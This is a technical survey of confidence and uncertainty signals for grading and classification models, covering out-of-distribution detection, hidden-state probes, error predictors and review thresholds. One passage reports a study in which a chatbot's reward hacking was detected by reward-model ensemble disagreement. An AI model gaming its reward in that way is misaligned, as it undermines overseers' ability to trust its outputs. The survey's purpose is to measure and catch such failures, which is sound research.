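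Measuring how probable a text is doesn't show whether it is unfamiliar either. Suppose half the training essays answer one of 10 set questions, and the other half answer one of 1,000. An accurate model of the training data would give an essay on one of the 1,000 questions about a hundredth of the probability of an essay on one of the 10, although both are familiar. (Li and colleagues make the same point with breeds of dogs and cats.) The firm wants to know whether the text is more probable under some other source, and that depends on the other source too.

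The argument that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data grow, while foreign inputs stay just as foreign, needs some qualification. In the earlier example of a Bayesian last layer, the uncertainty was 0.1 for a text that differed in length and 1 for a text that differed in legal citations. With 100 times as many training pairs of the same kind, these values would fall to 0.01 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 would then miss the second text, but AUROC would not change because the second text would still rank above the first.

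Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that out-of-distribution detection got worse with more training data. Their detection score was the top probability after averaging over the uncertain weights, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with doubt about the label. As the epistemic part shrinks, this score approaches the ordinary confidence of a single model. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the mixed score than against ranking documents by epistemic uncertainty alone.

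### Missing a foreign text or missing an error

The BART experiment shows why the definition of failure matters. BART had learned from the MultiNLI collection to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, between 95.0 and 95.7 percent of the SNLI pairs passed. With random numbers in place of the confidence values, 95 percent would have passed, so the confidence values gave essentially no information about which collection a pair came from, at least at that threshold.

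For QNLI, another collection, the share that passed is above 92 percent in the paper's text but ranges from 82.6 to 88.4 percent in its detailed results. Even the lower figures are poor for a detector.

Because SNLI uses the same set of labels as BART, BART may have labelled many of the pairs that passed correctly, but Li and colleagues report no accuracy for either collection. Suppose BART labels 90 percent of SNLI pairs correctly. A perfect detector of SNLI would then discard nine correct labels for every wrong one. A user who wanted correct labels would do better to accept everything, or to use a signal that could identify the wrong 10 percent. The experiment cannot show whether BART's confidence could identify them.

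The QNLI result is harder to excuse. Each QNLI pair contains a question and a sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence answers the question. A question neither follows from a sentence nor contradicts it, so BART's labels don't properly fit. These pairs are more like the fee schedule that a clerk uploads by mistake, where accepting any score is a failure.

So the critique applies most directly to documents that have no valid score. When the teachers' rubric can sensibly judge a memo, failing to detect that it is a memo may be harmless. It may even be a good sign, because a grader that ignores irrelevant differences between memos and essays will produce similar embeddings for both. Li and colleagues say that many users should prefer a model that handles mild changes to one that only flags them.

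Training a model to detect foreign examples can make it less accurate. In outlier exposure, the developer adds foreign examples to the training data and trains the model to be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues did this with an image classifier, it got better at detecting most kinds of foreign image, but its accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on images of familiar classes that came from other sources or had added distortion. A memo grader trained this way might flag memos more often and grade them less accurately.

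Giving the model an extra label for "anything else" has a different weakness, which is that it may miss inputs unlike the examples used to train that label. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to the familiar classes. Similarly, using invoices as examples might help a firm's model catch a fee schedule but do little to help it catch poems.

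### Tests that measure both

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested the same signals on both tasks. They trained image classifiers on skin photographs and breast ultrasound scans without rulers or written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as the foreign inputs. These images still had a correct diagnosis, so they resemble the memos more than the fee schedule.

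| Images | Network | Top probability: foreign images | Top probability: wrong diagnoses | Mahalanobis distance: foreign images | Mahalanobis distance: wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Skin | VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.578 |
| Breast | ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.663 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Breast | VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.522 |

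The figures are AUROCs. In every row, distance was much better than confidence at recognising foreign images but worse at finding wrong diagnoses, though only slightly worse in the first row. On the breast scans, distance was hardly better than guessing at finding errors. Someone who picked the signal that best detected foreign images would have had the worse one for deciding which diagnoses to check.

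Part of the gap could come from measuring distance at an early layer of the network, which was used because early layers are best at detecting things like rulers. But the paper reports that distance was also a poor guide to errors at other layers. The test was small, with only about 140 familiar skin images and 55 familiar breast scans held out, and neither signal was good at finding errors.

Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the ruler or annotation out of all 478 foreign images and ran the classifiers again, which showed that some diagnoses had been right only because the ruler or annotation was there. When they kept only confident predictions, these cases made up a larger share of the remaining foreign images. This could make confidence look better at detecting errors than it would be if the ruler or annotation stopped helping. A memo grader would have the same problem if its grades for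 long memos were right only because this year's best trainees write at length.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (Larson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) tested models on both unfamiliar sources and unfamiliar categories. The models had been trained to sort scanned pages into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and memos, using only pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The researchers collected 1,002 pages that belonged to those categories but came from elsewhere, and 3,415 pages that belonged to none of them, such as sheet music and court documents. The table gives results for four of the six models, with top probability as the signal.

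| Model | Accuracy, tobacco pages | Accuracy, familiar categories from new sources | AUROC, tobacco pages against foreign categories | AUROC, new sources against foreign categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 93.3% | 78.6% | 0.894 | 0.728 |
| VGG-16 | 90.5% | 66.8% | 0.881 | 0.649 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 59.8% | 0.849 | 0.581 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7% | 55.6% | 0.842 | 0.620 |

LayoutLMv2 also reads the words on the page, while the other three use only the image. All four were fairly good at separating tobacco pages from foreign categories, which is the usual test. They were much worse when the familiar categories also came from new sources. The energy score, the study's other signal, had the same problem. A firm that tested its detector only on separating school essays from fee schedules could therefore get an excellent result from a detector that confuses good legal memos with fee schedules.

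Some of this confusion may be reasonable. The models mislabelled between 21 and 44 percent of the pages from new sources, so low confidence was justified for many of those pages. A trust signal should give low values to both a mislabelled memo and a page of sheet music, but the foreign-category test counts the memo's low value as a mistake. Larson and colleagues don't report how well confidence separated right labels from wrong ones within the new-source pages, which a user of those labels would need to know.

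The results by category show that a change of source is a poor predictor of error. On scientific publications from new sources, all six models were right at least 92 percent of the time. On specifications, the best model was right 41 percent of the time and the worst 11.5 percent. Each group has only a few dozen pages, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Later work mostly supports the view that OOD detection and error detection need different signals. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did worse at finding errors. No comparable test exists for small models that grade documents, so it is uncertain how large the gap would be for them.

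For reward models, the closest evidence comes from Sahoo and colleagues, whose ensemble disagreed more as their measure of damage from reward hacking rose. They also measured how far the chatbot's answers were from the average training example in one reward model's embedding. Across their training conditions, this distance fell as disagreement rose, so a distance detector would have rated the most damaging condition as the most familiar. But there were only three conditions, and a pattern this consistent would arise by chance one time in six. The answers had also become less varied, which may explain part of the pattern.

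### Whether wider pretraining solves the problem

A common reply to the critique is that modern networks learn from so much varied data that their embeddings contain far more information than the final task requires. A grader built on a general language model was probably pretrained on some legal writing, so it may represent a memo differently from an essay even if its training as a grader never required that.

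Li and colleagues accept that wide pretraining usually helps. They compared 54 image models and found that detection generally improved with accuracy on familiar images. Among the most accurate models, though, the pretraining data mattered more. Models whose pretraining data had included the "foreign" classes were much better at detection than other strong models with about the same accuracy on familiar images.

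This helps in practice if the pretraining data cover the documents a firm is likely to receive. But even the largest model they tested for overlapping embeddings, pretrained on images from across the internet, had more than 5 percent error of the kind they consider impossible to remove. Its useless directions added further error.

A developer also can't infer from a model's good accuracy that it will detect unfamiliar inputs well. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) compares two similar image models on one collection of unfamiliar images. At the usual threshold, Mahalanobis distance failed to flag 31.3 percent of these images with one model and 58.2 percent with the other. A good result in one setting also may not carry over to another. Across the 17 image collections in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), Mahalanobis distance did best on average but failed badly on ImageNet.

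For a grader, wide pretraining would improve only the detection of unfamiliar documents. It might also make the grader more accurate on them, but then the gap $e_u - e_f$ would shrink and unfamiliarity would become a weaker sign of error.

### Using confidence and distance together

If distance detects foreign inputs and confidence detects errors, a user could require a score to pass both checks. Anthony and Kamnitsas tried this by removing the images with the largest distances and then the least confident predictions. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer of them depended on a ruler or annotation, but the user had to discard more images. Removing images by distance alone sometimes left diagnoses that were less accurate than those in the original set.

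Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested the same idea on standard image collections. They count an accepted prediction as an error if its label is wrong or the image is out-of-distribution. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Confidence alone | Mahalanobis distance alone | Both |
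|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Similar to the familiar ones | 0.203 | 0.340 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.368 | 0.465 | 0.355 |
| ImageNet | Similar to the familiar ones | 0.241 | 0.252 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | Very different | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.077 |

Adding distance to confidence helped most when the foreign images were very different from the training images, and made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 when they were similar. Distance alone was never better than confidence alone, even though this measure counts every rejected foreign image in a signal's favor.

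The figures for the combination are also best cases. At each level of coverage, the researchers used the pair of thresholds that gave the fewest errors on the test data, so adding a second signal could never make the result worse. In a fairer test, they chose the thresholds with one foreign collection and used them on another, of handwritten digits. The F1 score, which rewards accepting correct labels and rejecting everything else, was 24.4 for confidence alone and 26.0 for confidence plus a different foreign-image detector. With thresholds chosen on the test data, the scores were 27.2 and 31.9, so choosing the thresholds in advance cut the benefit of the second signal by about two thirds.

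Counting every foreign image as an error makes sense here because the images belonged to none of the familiar classes. Doing the same for legal memos with valid grades would be wrong and would exaggerate the value of a distance check.

Adding the two signals together is less dependable. Li and colleagues summed standardised confidence and Mahalanobis distance, which improved detection for some models on pictures of textures but had no clear advantage on two other unfamiliar collections. An unfamiliar input with the same embedding as a familiar one also gets the same confidence, so combining the two signals still can't identify it.

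### Tying distance to correctness

Another approach is to use distance only to the extent that it predicts mistakes. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures Mahalanobis distances at several layers of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they answer questions. It then trains a linear regression to predict from those distances whether an answer is correct. Across eleven datasets, this method was better than earlier ones at choosing which answers to keep. But it needs examples labeled as correct or incorrect, and it performed worse on data unlike those examples.

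*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends a comparison from the reward model to a stronger judge when it is far from the training data. It doesn't send comparisons in which the two answers are simply close in quality, because a stronger judge can do little about differences in human taste. This use of distance is sensible if the reward model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar comparisons, which a developer would have to check.

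Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds distance into the confidence value itself. The method adds a small network to a frozen language model and compares each new document with the training documents in that network's embedding. The confidence in label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_k}}{\sum_j (2+q)^{\,d\,z_j}}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$. To get the similarity $q$, one starts with the nearest training document and counts outwards, stopping at the first one that the model labelled wrongly or that has a different label from the new document. The distance term $d$ compares the gap between the new document and its nearest training document with the same gap for held-out familiar documents. If the gap is larger than 90 percent of theirs, $d$ is 0.1, and if it is larger than all of them, $d$ is 0. (The method calculates $d$ separately for each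 label and keeps the lowest value.)

Suppose a pass-or-fail grader outputs a logit of 2 for "pass" and 0 for "fail". Ordinary softmax always gives "pass" a confidence of 0.88, but with the new formula, the confidence also depends on the document's neighbours.

| Nearest training documents | $q$ | $d$ | Confidence in "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close by, and the ten nearest are correctly graded passes | 10 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
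| Close by, but the grader got the nearest one wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Far away, and the ten nearest are correctly graded passes | 10 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Farther away than for any held-out document | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, confidence in a familiar document drops when the grader has made mistakes on similar ones. A plain distance detector can't make this adjustment.

Schmaltz tested the method on Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. In one test, the model learned to label film reviews as positive or negative and then labelled social media posts. In another, it learned to judge whether simple statements were true and then judged statements written by a language model. The method used a second set of thresholds to accept labels only in regions where held-out data suggested at least 95 percent accuracy. The table compares the method with a similar added network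 that accepts any label with an ordinary softmax confidence of at least 0.95.

| Test texts | New method: accuracy on all texts | Share accepted | Accuracy among accepted | Ordinary confidence: accuracy on all texts | Share accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96% | 68% | 99% | 96% | 84% | 99% |
| Social media posts | 88% | 1% | 100% | 59% | 9% | 85% |
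| Generated statements | 79% | 12% | 100% | 62% | 41% | 87% |

The new method met the 95 percent target on all three sets, while ordinary confidence missed it on both sets of unfamiliar texts. However, the new method accepted only about 50 of the 4,750 social media posts. Since 88 percent of the labels were right, it rejected more than 4,000 correct ones. It was mostly detecting that the posts were not film reviews. Ordinary softmax on the same trained network would have accepted 87 percent of the posts with 91 percent accuracy, which a user who could tolerate 9 percent errors would much prefer.

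The results for the generated statements also call for caution, because there were only 245 of them. The method accepted roughly 30, all of them true statements that the model had labelled "true", so it accepted no "false" verdicts. With Mixtral, a 47-billion-parameter model, it accepted nothing at the 95 percent target. Schmaltz, who works at the company Reexpress AI, considers rejecting everything better than missing the target. That is true for some uses, but a firm that has to grade all its memos would need to send every one to the lawyers.

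Schmaltz suggests making the method less strict on new material by adding labelled documents to the comparison set. This doesn't require retraining the model, and it changes $q$ and $d$ but not the labels. If lawyers graded some memos, a new memo could receive high confidence if it was close to several that the grader had got right, but not if it was close to a known mistake. The method would need adapting for grades from 0 to 100, perhaps by counting a neighbour as a match if its grade is within 10 points. Schmaltz did not test either change, and both depend on having enough memos with reference grades.

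## Predictors trained to recognise the scorer's errors

Once people have checked some of a model's scores, a developer can train a second, much smaller model to predict which new scores are wrong. This error predictor can learn to ignore document differences that don't affect accuracy, which a distance detector can't do. But the checked scores usually come from familiar documents, and what the predictor learns from them may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

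### How to train one

For the memo grader, the developer could use teacher-marked school essays that the grader was not trained on, because it would probably make unusually few mistakes on its own training essays. The grader scores these essays, and the developer sets $r = 1$ for every score within 10 points of the teacher's mark and $r = 0$ for the rest.

The predictor's input can be an embedding of the document from a separate model, which works even if the scorer is a commercial service that returns only scores. A developer who can run the scorer can instead use its hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes just before the scorer produces the score. Unlike a separate embedding, the hidden state can reflect how the scorer processed the document.

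The simplest predictor on a hidden state $h$ is a linear probe:

$$c = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, $h$ has 4,096 entries, so the probe has only 4,097 parameters. The developer can choose them by minimising the Brier score on the training examples, which is lowest on average when the confidence given to a group of scores matches the fraction that are right. If 70 percent of a group of similar scores are right, giving them all a confidence of 0.7 produces an average loss of 0.21, while 0.5 and 0.9 both produce 0.25.

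The number of labels needed varies widely. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tested models solving problems step by step, 20 labelled problems were enough for an AUROC of 0.956 on similar problems. Other studies used thousands of labels.

The developer must also choose which layer to probe. *Inside the Scorer* used probes to recover human grades from the hidden states of 25 models, and the signal usually faded towards the final layer. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* found that the choice of layer matters more on unfamiliar data. It trained over 2,000 probes on two models (8 and 9 billion parameters) that answered questions and wrote summaries, and measured ranking on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On familiar datasets, middle-layer probes averaged 0.58 and last-layer probes 0.52. On unfamiliar datasets, the averages fell to 0.27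 and 0.06. A developer who compares layers only on familiar documents would see little reason to avoid the last one.

### Well-calibrated probes that barely rank errors

In December 2025, Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes for eight judge models that compared pairs of answers and had 8 to 109 billion parameters. Half of the 4,000 training pairs had one objectively correct answer, and the other half were labelled by human preference. Each judge wrote out its reasoning, including any doubts, and the probe then used the hidden state at the last token. For the 8-billion-parameter judges, the hidden state came from layer 16, about halfway through the network.

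The table gives the Kuiper statistic, a measure of calibration error, for an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Agreement is the share of ten sampled verdicts with the same answer.

| Test pairs | Judge's accuracy | Probe | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with a correct answer | about 56% | 0.047 | 0.182 | 0.159 |
| JudgeBench | 55% | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.077 |
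| RewardBench | 74% | 0.120 | 0.032 | 0.039 |

The probe was much better calibrated than stated confidence on the familiar pairs and on JudgeBench, which is both new and difficult. On RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe. Agreement was almost as well calibrated as the probe on JudgeBench, but it took ten runs of the judge instead of one.

The judge's accuracy explains most of the reversal. On pairs like those in the training set, the judge was right only about 57 percent of the time, so the probe learned to give modest confidences. These were too low for the easier RewardBench, where the judge's high stated confidence was close to its actual accuracy. Radharapu and colleagues call the probe conservative and consider this an advantage where false confidence is harmful.

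A rough calculation suggests that a constant confidence would have been better calibrated than the probe on the two difficult sets. Giving every verdict a confidence of 0.57 would produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.01 on the familiar pairs, 0.02 on JudgeBench and 0.17 on RewardBench, compared with 0.075, 0.119 and 0.145 for the probe. The constant would also have shown the same reversal, so the probe's good calibration on the difficult sets is not evidence that it learned anything about individual verdicts.

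The ranking results confirm this concern. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC for this judge was 0.524, against 0.468 for stated confidence. With 620 pairs, 0.524 can't be distinguished from chance. The judge itself was barely more accurate than chance on these pairs, so its hidden state may have contained little for a probe to detect. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge with about 80 percent accuracy, the probe's AUROC was 0.712, slightly above the 0.692 for stated confidence.

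The choice of loss also affected calibration. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, replacing the Brier loss with cross-entropy cut the Kuiper statistic on RewardBench from 0.117 to 0.037 but raised it on JudgeBench from 0.055 to 0.190. To choose between the two losses, a developer would need to know how accurate the judge is on the new pairs.

### Log-probability against a trained predictor

*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) directly compares trained and untrained signals. Each signal was used to identify which questions three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had answered wrongly, so that a system could pass those questions to a larger model.

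The main untrained signal was the average log-probability of the $T$ tokens in the answer:

$$\bar\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t.$$

The trained signal was a logistic regression on an embedding of the question. Nguyen trained it on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, labelled by whether the model had answered correctly. Nguyen then tested both signals on other MMLU-Pro questions and on TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers. The figures are AUROCs.

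| Model | Log-probability, MMLU-Pro | Predictor, MMLU-Pro | Log-probability, TriviaQA | Predictor, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

On familiar questions, only Qwen showed a clear difference between the two. On TriviaQA, the predictor's performance fell almost to chance. More labels would probably not have helped much, since its results on MMLU-Pro stopped improving consistently after 250 to 500 examples.

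Log-probability's AUROC may have risen on TriviaQA just because errors there are easier to rank. Nothing about this signal came from MMLU-Pro, so TriviaQA was no more unfamiliar data for it than MMLU-Pro was, and the rise doesn't mean that it works better on such data. Nguyen also didn't train a predictor on TriviaQA, so some of the predictor's fall could be because a TriviaQA question's embedding reveals little about the question's difficulty.

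The other signals did worse on MMLU-Pro. Asking a model whether it was confident it could answer, and using the probability of "yes" as the signal, gave AUROCs of 0.562 to 0.638. Two-sample consistency, which compared the wording of two answers to the same question, gave AUROCs of 0.504 to 0.604. Comparing wording is a weak form of repeated scoring, because two correct answers can use different words.

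Knowledge similarity measured how close a question was to entries in a reference collection. Its AUROC was between 0.413 and 0.426, so the models were more often wrong on questions that resembled the collection. Nguyen had built the collection from the same source as the test questions, and hard subjects such as law, where accuracy was 16.2 percent, happened to have close matches.

Averaging all the signals lowered Qwen's AUROC from 0.714 to 0.523, and averaging only log-probability and the "yes" probability gave 0.634. The losses were smaller for the other two models, whose signals were closer in quality. An equal average gives a poor signal as much weight as a good one. The random forest that Cong and colleagues used for short answers could avoid this because it learned from labels how much to rely on each signal.

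The reference labels were noisy too. A large language model marked between 74 and 97 percent of each model's MMLU-Pro answers, and two such markers disagreed on 13 of 100 sampled answers. Nguyen estimates that this makes any single AUROC uncertain by about 0.05. That is as large as the biggest gap between log-probability and the predictor on MMLU-Pro, but far smaller than the average gap of 0.24 on TriviaQA.

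These results may also overstate how useful log-probability is as a signal for grading. An answer to a question contains the tokens that could be wrong, while a grade is often a single token. In the grading experiments of Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, the smaller models' token probabilities did little better than guessing.

### Whether reading the model is enough

Nguyen explains the contrast by arguing that the predictor learned which MMLU-Pro questions are hard, while log-probability measured how the model produced its answer. A predictor trained on Qwen's mistakes found Llama's and Mistral's mistakes about as well (0.663 to 0.675), which is strong evidence that it had mostly learned about the questions.

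An error predictor for the memo grader could fail in the same way. Suppose the grader misgrades 40 percent of poetry essays but only 10 percent of sport essays. A predictor trained on essay embeddings would learn this difference. Its confidence in the grade for a legal memo would then depend on whether the memo's embedding happened to be closer to those of the poetry essays or the sport essays.

However, the two signals also differ in that only one was trained. Hidden-state probes can help separate the explanations because they use the model's internal states but are also trained on labelled examples. If using those states were enough for good transfer, the probes should transfer well.

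Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, fitted a linear probe to the final layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that answered questions. For comparison, they trained predictors on embeddings of the text. Nearly all the training questions came from SQuAD, in which the answer appears in an accompanying passage. They then tested the signals on six other datasets.

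| Signal | AUROC, familiar datasets | Average AUROC, six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Text-embedding predictors | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe kept its lead, but the text predictors lost no more than log-probability did, which doesn't fit Nguyen's account. These predictors had advantages over Nguyen's, since they used the passage and the answer as well as the question and had about 75,000 training examples. The new datasets also supplied a passage with each question, so the shift was probably much milder.

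Here the probe ranked errors well but was badly calibrated, the opposite of the pattern in the study of judges. Its ECE was 0.22, partly because the training had given less weight to correct answers. Rescaling on labelled examples cut this to 0.006. Poor calibration is the better problem for a developer to have, because rescaling cannot repair a poor ranking.

Although the ranking transferred well, the probe lost much of its practical value. On familiar data, the user could accept 62 percent of the answers, with 95 percent of those correct. On the new datasets, the user could accept only 21 percent at the same accuracy, even with the threshold chosen on the new answers. The model was also right less often there (65 percent against 81), which makes any accuracy target harder to reach.

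*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* reports less encouraging results. It gradually made the training data less like the test data, always with 1,800 training examples. The table shows its ranking measure for Llama 3.1 8B on datasets with short answers. The last column uses the probability of the whole answer, which requires no training.

| Where the probe's training examples came from | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Answer probability |
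|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The best probe beat answer probability only when it had trained on the same dataset. On long answers and summaries, the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and answer probability was no use either, at −0.01. (The long-answer results depend heavily on how one marks the answers. With a language model as the marker, the same probes kept between 24 and 42 percent of their original value.)

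A new probe trained on each dataset could still separate good answers from bad ones, so the hidden states still contained the information, but the direction that separated the answers had changed. Something similar could happen to the memo grader if, for instance, its errors on essays came mostly from unusual vocabulary, but its errors on memos, where such vocabulary is normal, came from missing precedents. The old probe would then flag the wrong memos, and correcting it would require graded memos.

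Hidden-state probes may also learn which inputs are hard, as embedding predictors do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success in mathematics and coding from hidden states computed before the model had written anything. Such a probe detects how difficult the question is for that model, since there is no answer yet to contain an error. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the comparison included question difficulty, though they could still separate two answers to the same question.

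Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found the same tendency in models that judged computer programs. Two models, with 20 and 30 billion parameters, decided whether programs were correct, and probes predicted whether each verdict was right. When the probes moved from competition problems to practical programming tasks, their AUROCs fell from 0.829 and 0.699 to about 0.48 for both models. The models' own confidence had AUROCs of 0.598 and 0.552 on the practical tasks, which is poor but better than the probes.

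They also tested probes on programs in a different programming language from the training examples. For the larger model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.668 over all verdicts but about 0.62 among programs written for the same problem. Limiting the probe to six directions that controlled the model's verdict raised the overall AUROC to 0.728 but left the AUROC within problems about the same. The improvement therefore came mainly from recognising problems on which the judge was unreliable. The smaller model did not show this improvement.

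Some probes keep their advantage under narrow changes. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe beat the model's own confidence for all six models tested, without being refitted, when researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of competing information. The task stayed the same each time.

Together, these studies support a narrower version of Nguyen's explanation. Predictors that rely on the difficulty of familiar inputs do transfer badly, but using the model's hidden state doesn't prevent this. Log-probability's main advantage is probably that it involves no rule learned from one dataset. It relies only on improbable answers being wrong more often, which is true of many short factual answers but not of many long ones.

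A developer can use a probe on familiar inputs and rely less on it elsewhere. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* tried this by giving answer probability more weight as an input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data increased. For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and between 0.57 and 0.61 under the four shifts, and it nearly always matched or beat both the probe and answer probability used alone. It didn't help with long answers, where answer probability was no better than guessing.

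### Error predictors for safety classifiers

Two studies from 2026 tested error predictors on small models that label documents. With only two labels, predicting whether the model's label is wrong amounts to classifying the text again. If the model labels a text "safe" and the predictor estimates a 90 percent chance of error, it is also estimating a 90 percent chance that the text is unsafe.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained probes to detect wrong verdicts from three safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They counted a verdict as wrong if it disagreed with a larger language model applying a written policy. Each classifier had one probe for its "safe" verdicts and another for its "unsafe" ones, because signs of harm in the text make a "safe" verdict less trustworthy and an "unsafe" verdict more so, and a single linear probe can't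 give the same feature both effects. Separate probes did better than a single probe for every classifier. A grader might also need separate probes for high and low grades, since polished prose could be a warning sign when the grade is 88 but not when it is 40.

The probes had AUROCs of 0.936 to 0.961 on familiar kinds of text. Reversing the verdicts they rated as probably wrong caught 29 to 81 percent of the unsafe texts the classifiers had missed. These results are strong partly because two of the classifiers had not been trained to enforce one of the policy's clauses, so the probes could correct a consistent difference in standards as well as occasional mistakes. New categories of harm require new labels and refitted probes.

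Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, used 13 datasets of harmful, manipulative and harmless texts. They trained each predictor on 12 and tested it, without refitting, on the one left out. Their embedding-based predictor was a small network that received an embedding of the text and the classifier's verdict. The table shows averages over the 13 tests.

| Safety classifier | Classifier's accuracy | Predictor's accuracy at telling right verdicts from wrong | Wrong verdicts found | Flagged verdicts that were wrong |
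|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion parameters | 58% | 73% | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 68% | 71% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion | 69% | 70% | 29% | 54% |

The second column is the baseline for the third, because a predictor that trusted every verdict would be right as often as the classifier. The predictor clearly improved on this baseline for the weakest classifier and made little difference for the other two. GPT-5.4, prompted with ten examples, did much better and found 72 percent of Granite Guardian's errors. But a model that large is mostly reclassifying the text, and running it on every text would defeat the purpose of using a small classifier.

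The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the embedding-based predictor beat the baseline, which assumes that every verdict is right, on only six of the 13 datasets.

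## Deciding which scores to accept and which to review

The simplest way to use a trust signal is to set a threshold $t$. The law firm accepts a grade if its confidence is at least $t$ and otherwise passes the memo to a lawyer. To choose $t$, the firm needs calibration documents, which have reference scores and were not used to train the grader or build the signal.

### What review and errors cost

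Suppose a lawyer's review costs 20 dollars and an uncaught wrong grade costs the firm 200. A grade with a probability $p$ of being wrong costs $200p$ dollars on average if the firm accepts it, so review pays when $p$ is above 10 percent. If the confidence is well calibrated, the firm should accept grades at 0.90 and above. With a review cost of $r$ and an error cost of $w$, the threshold is

$$t = 1 - \frac{r}{w}.$$

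This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get a share $q$ of the memos wrong, review is worthwhile only when $(p-q)w > r$. With $q$ at 5 percent, $p$ has to exceed 15 percent.

If the confidence is poorly calibrated, the firm can use memos that lawyers have already graded to find the cheapest confidence threshold. For the ten memos in the earlier table, reviewing everything costs 200 dollars and accepting everything costs 600. Accepting the two grades with the highest confidence and reviewing the other eight is cheapest, at 160 dollars. If an error cost only 50 dollars, accepting six would be cheapest.

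Some errors are also more serious than others. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) covers safety filters that have no human reviewer. Letting a harmful message through is usually worse than blocking a harmless one, so the filter blocks uncertain cases, and the threshold limits the share of harmful messages among those it allows.

### An early version in short-answer grading

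Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, divided grading between people and a small BERT model. They worked with ten English exam questions and 17 Japanese ones. They used a set of graded answers to find the threshold that let the model grade as many answers as possible while the typical error of the final grades stayed within a chosen limit. People would grade the rest.

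On new answers, the error stayed close to the limit in most settings. The choice of signal (top probability, a comparison of distances to training answers with the same and different grades, or a regression model's variance) made little difference. At the strictest limit, the model could keep about twice as many answers on questions where human graders agreed well as on questions where they agreed less.

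The limit applied to all the final grades, and the study counted the human ones as perfect. If the model keeps a quarter of the answers, its root-mean-square error on them can therefore be twice the limit, because the other three quarters contribute no error. A student whose answer the model graded would care more about the error among accepted grades, which selective risk measures.

### When 59 correct scores are enough

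A threshold may have worked on the calibration documents by luck. A short calculation gives the number of documents needed to make that unlikely.

Suppose the firm fixes $t$ before it sees any results. Lawyers then grade memos until 59 of them have a confidence above $t$, and the grader turns out to be right on all 59. If its true error rate above $t$ were 5 percent or more, the probability of this would be at most

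$$0.95^{59} = 0.0485.$$

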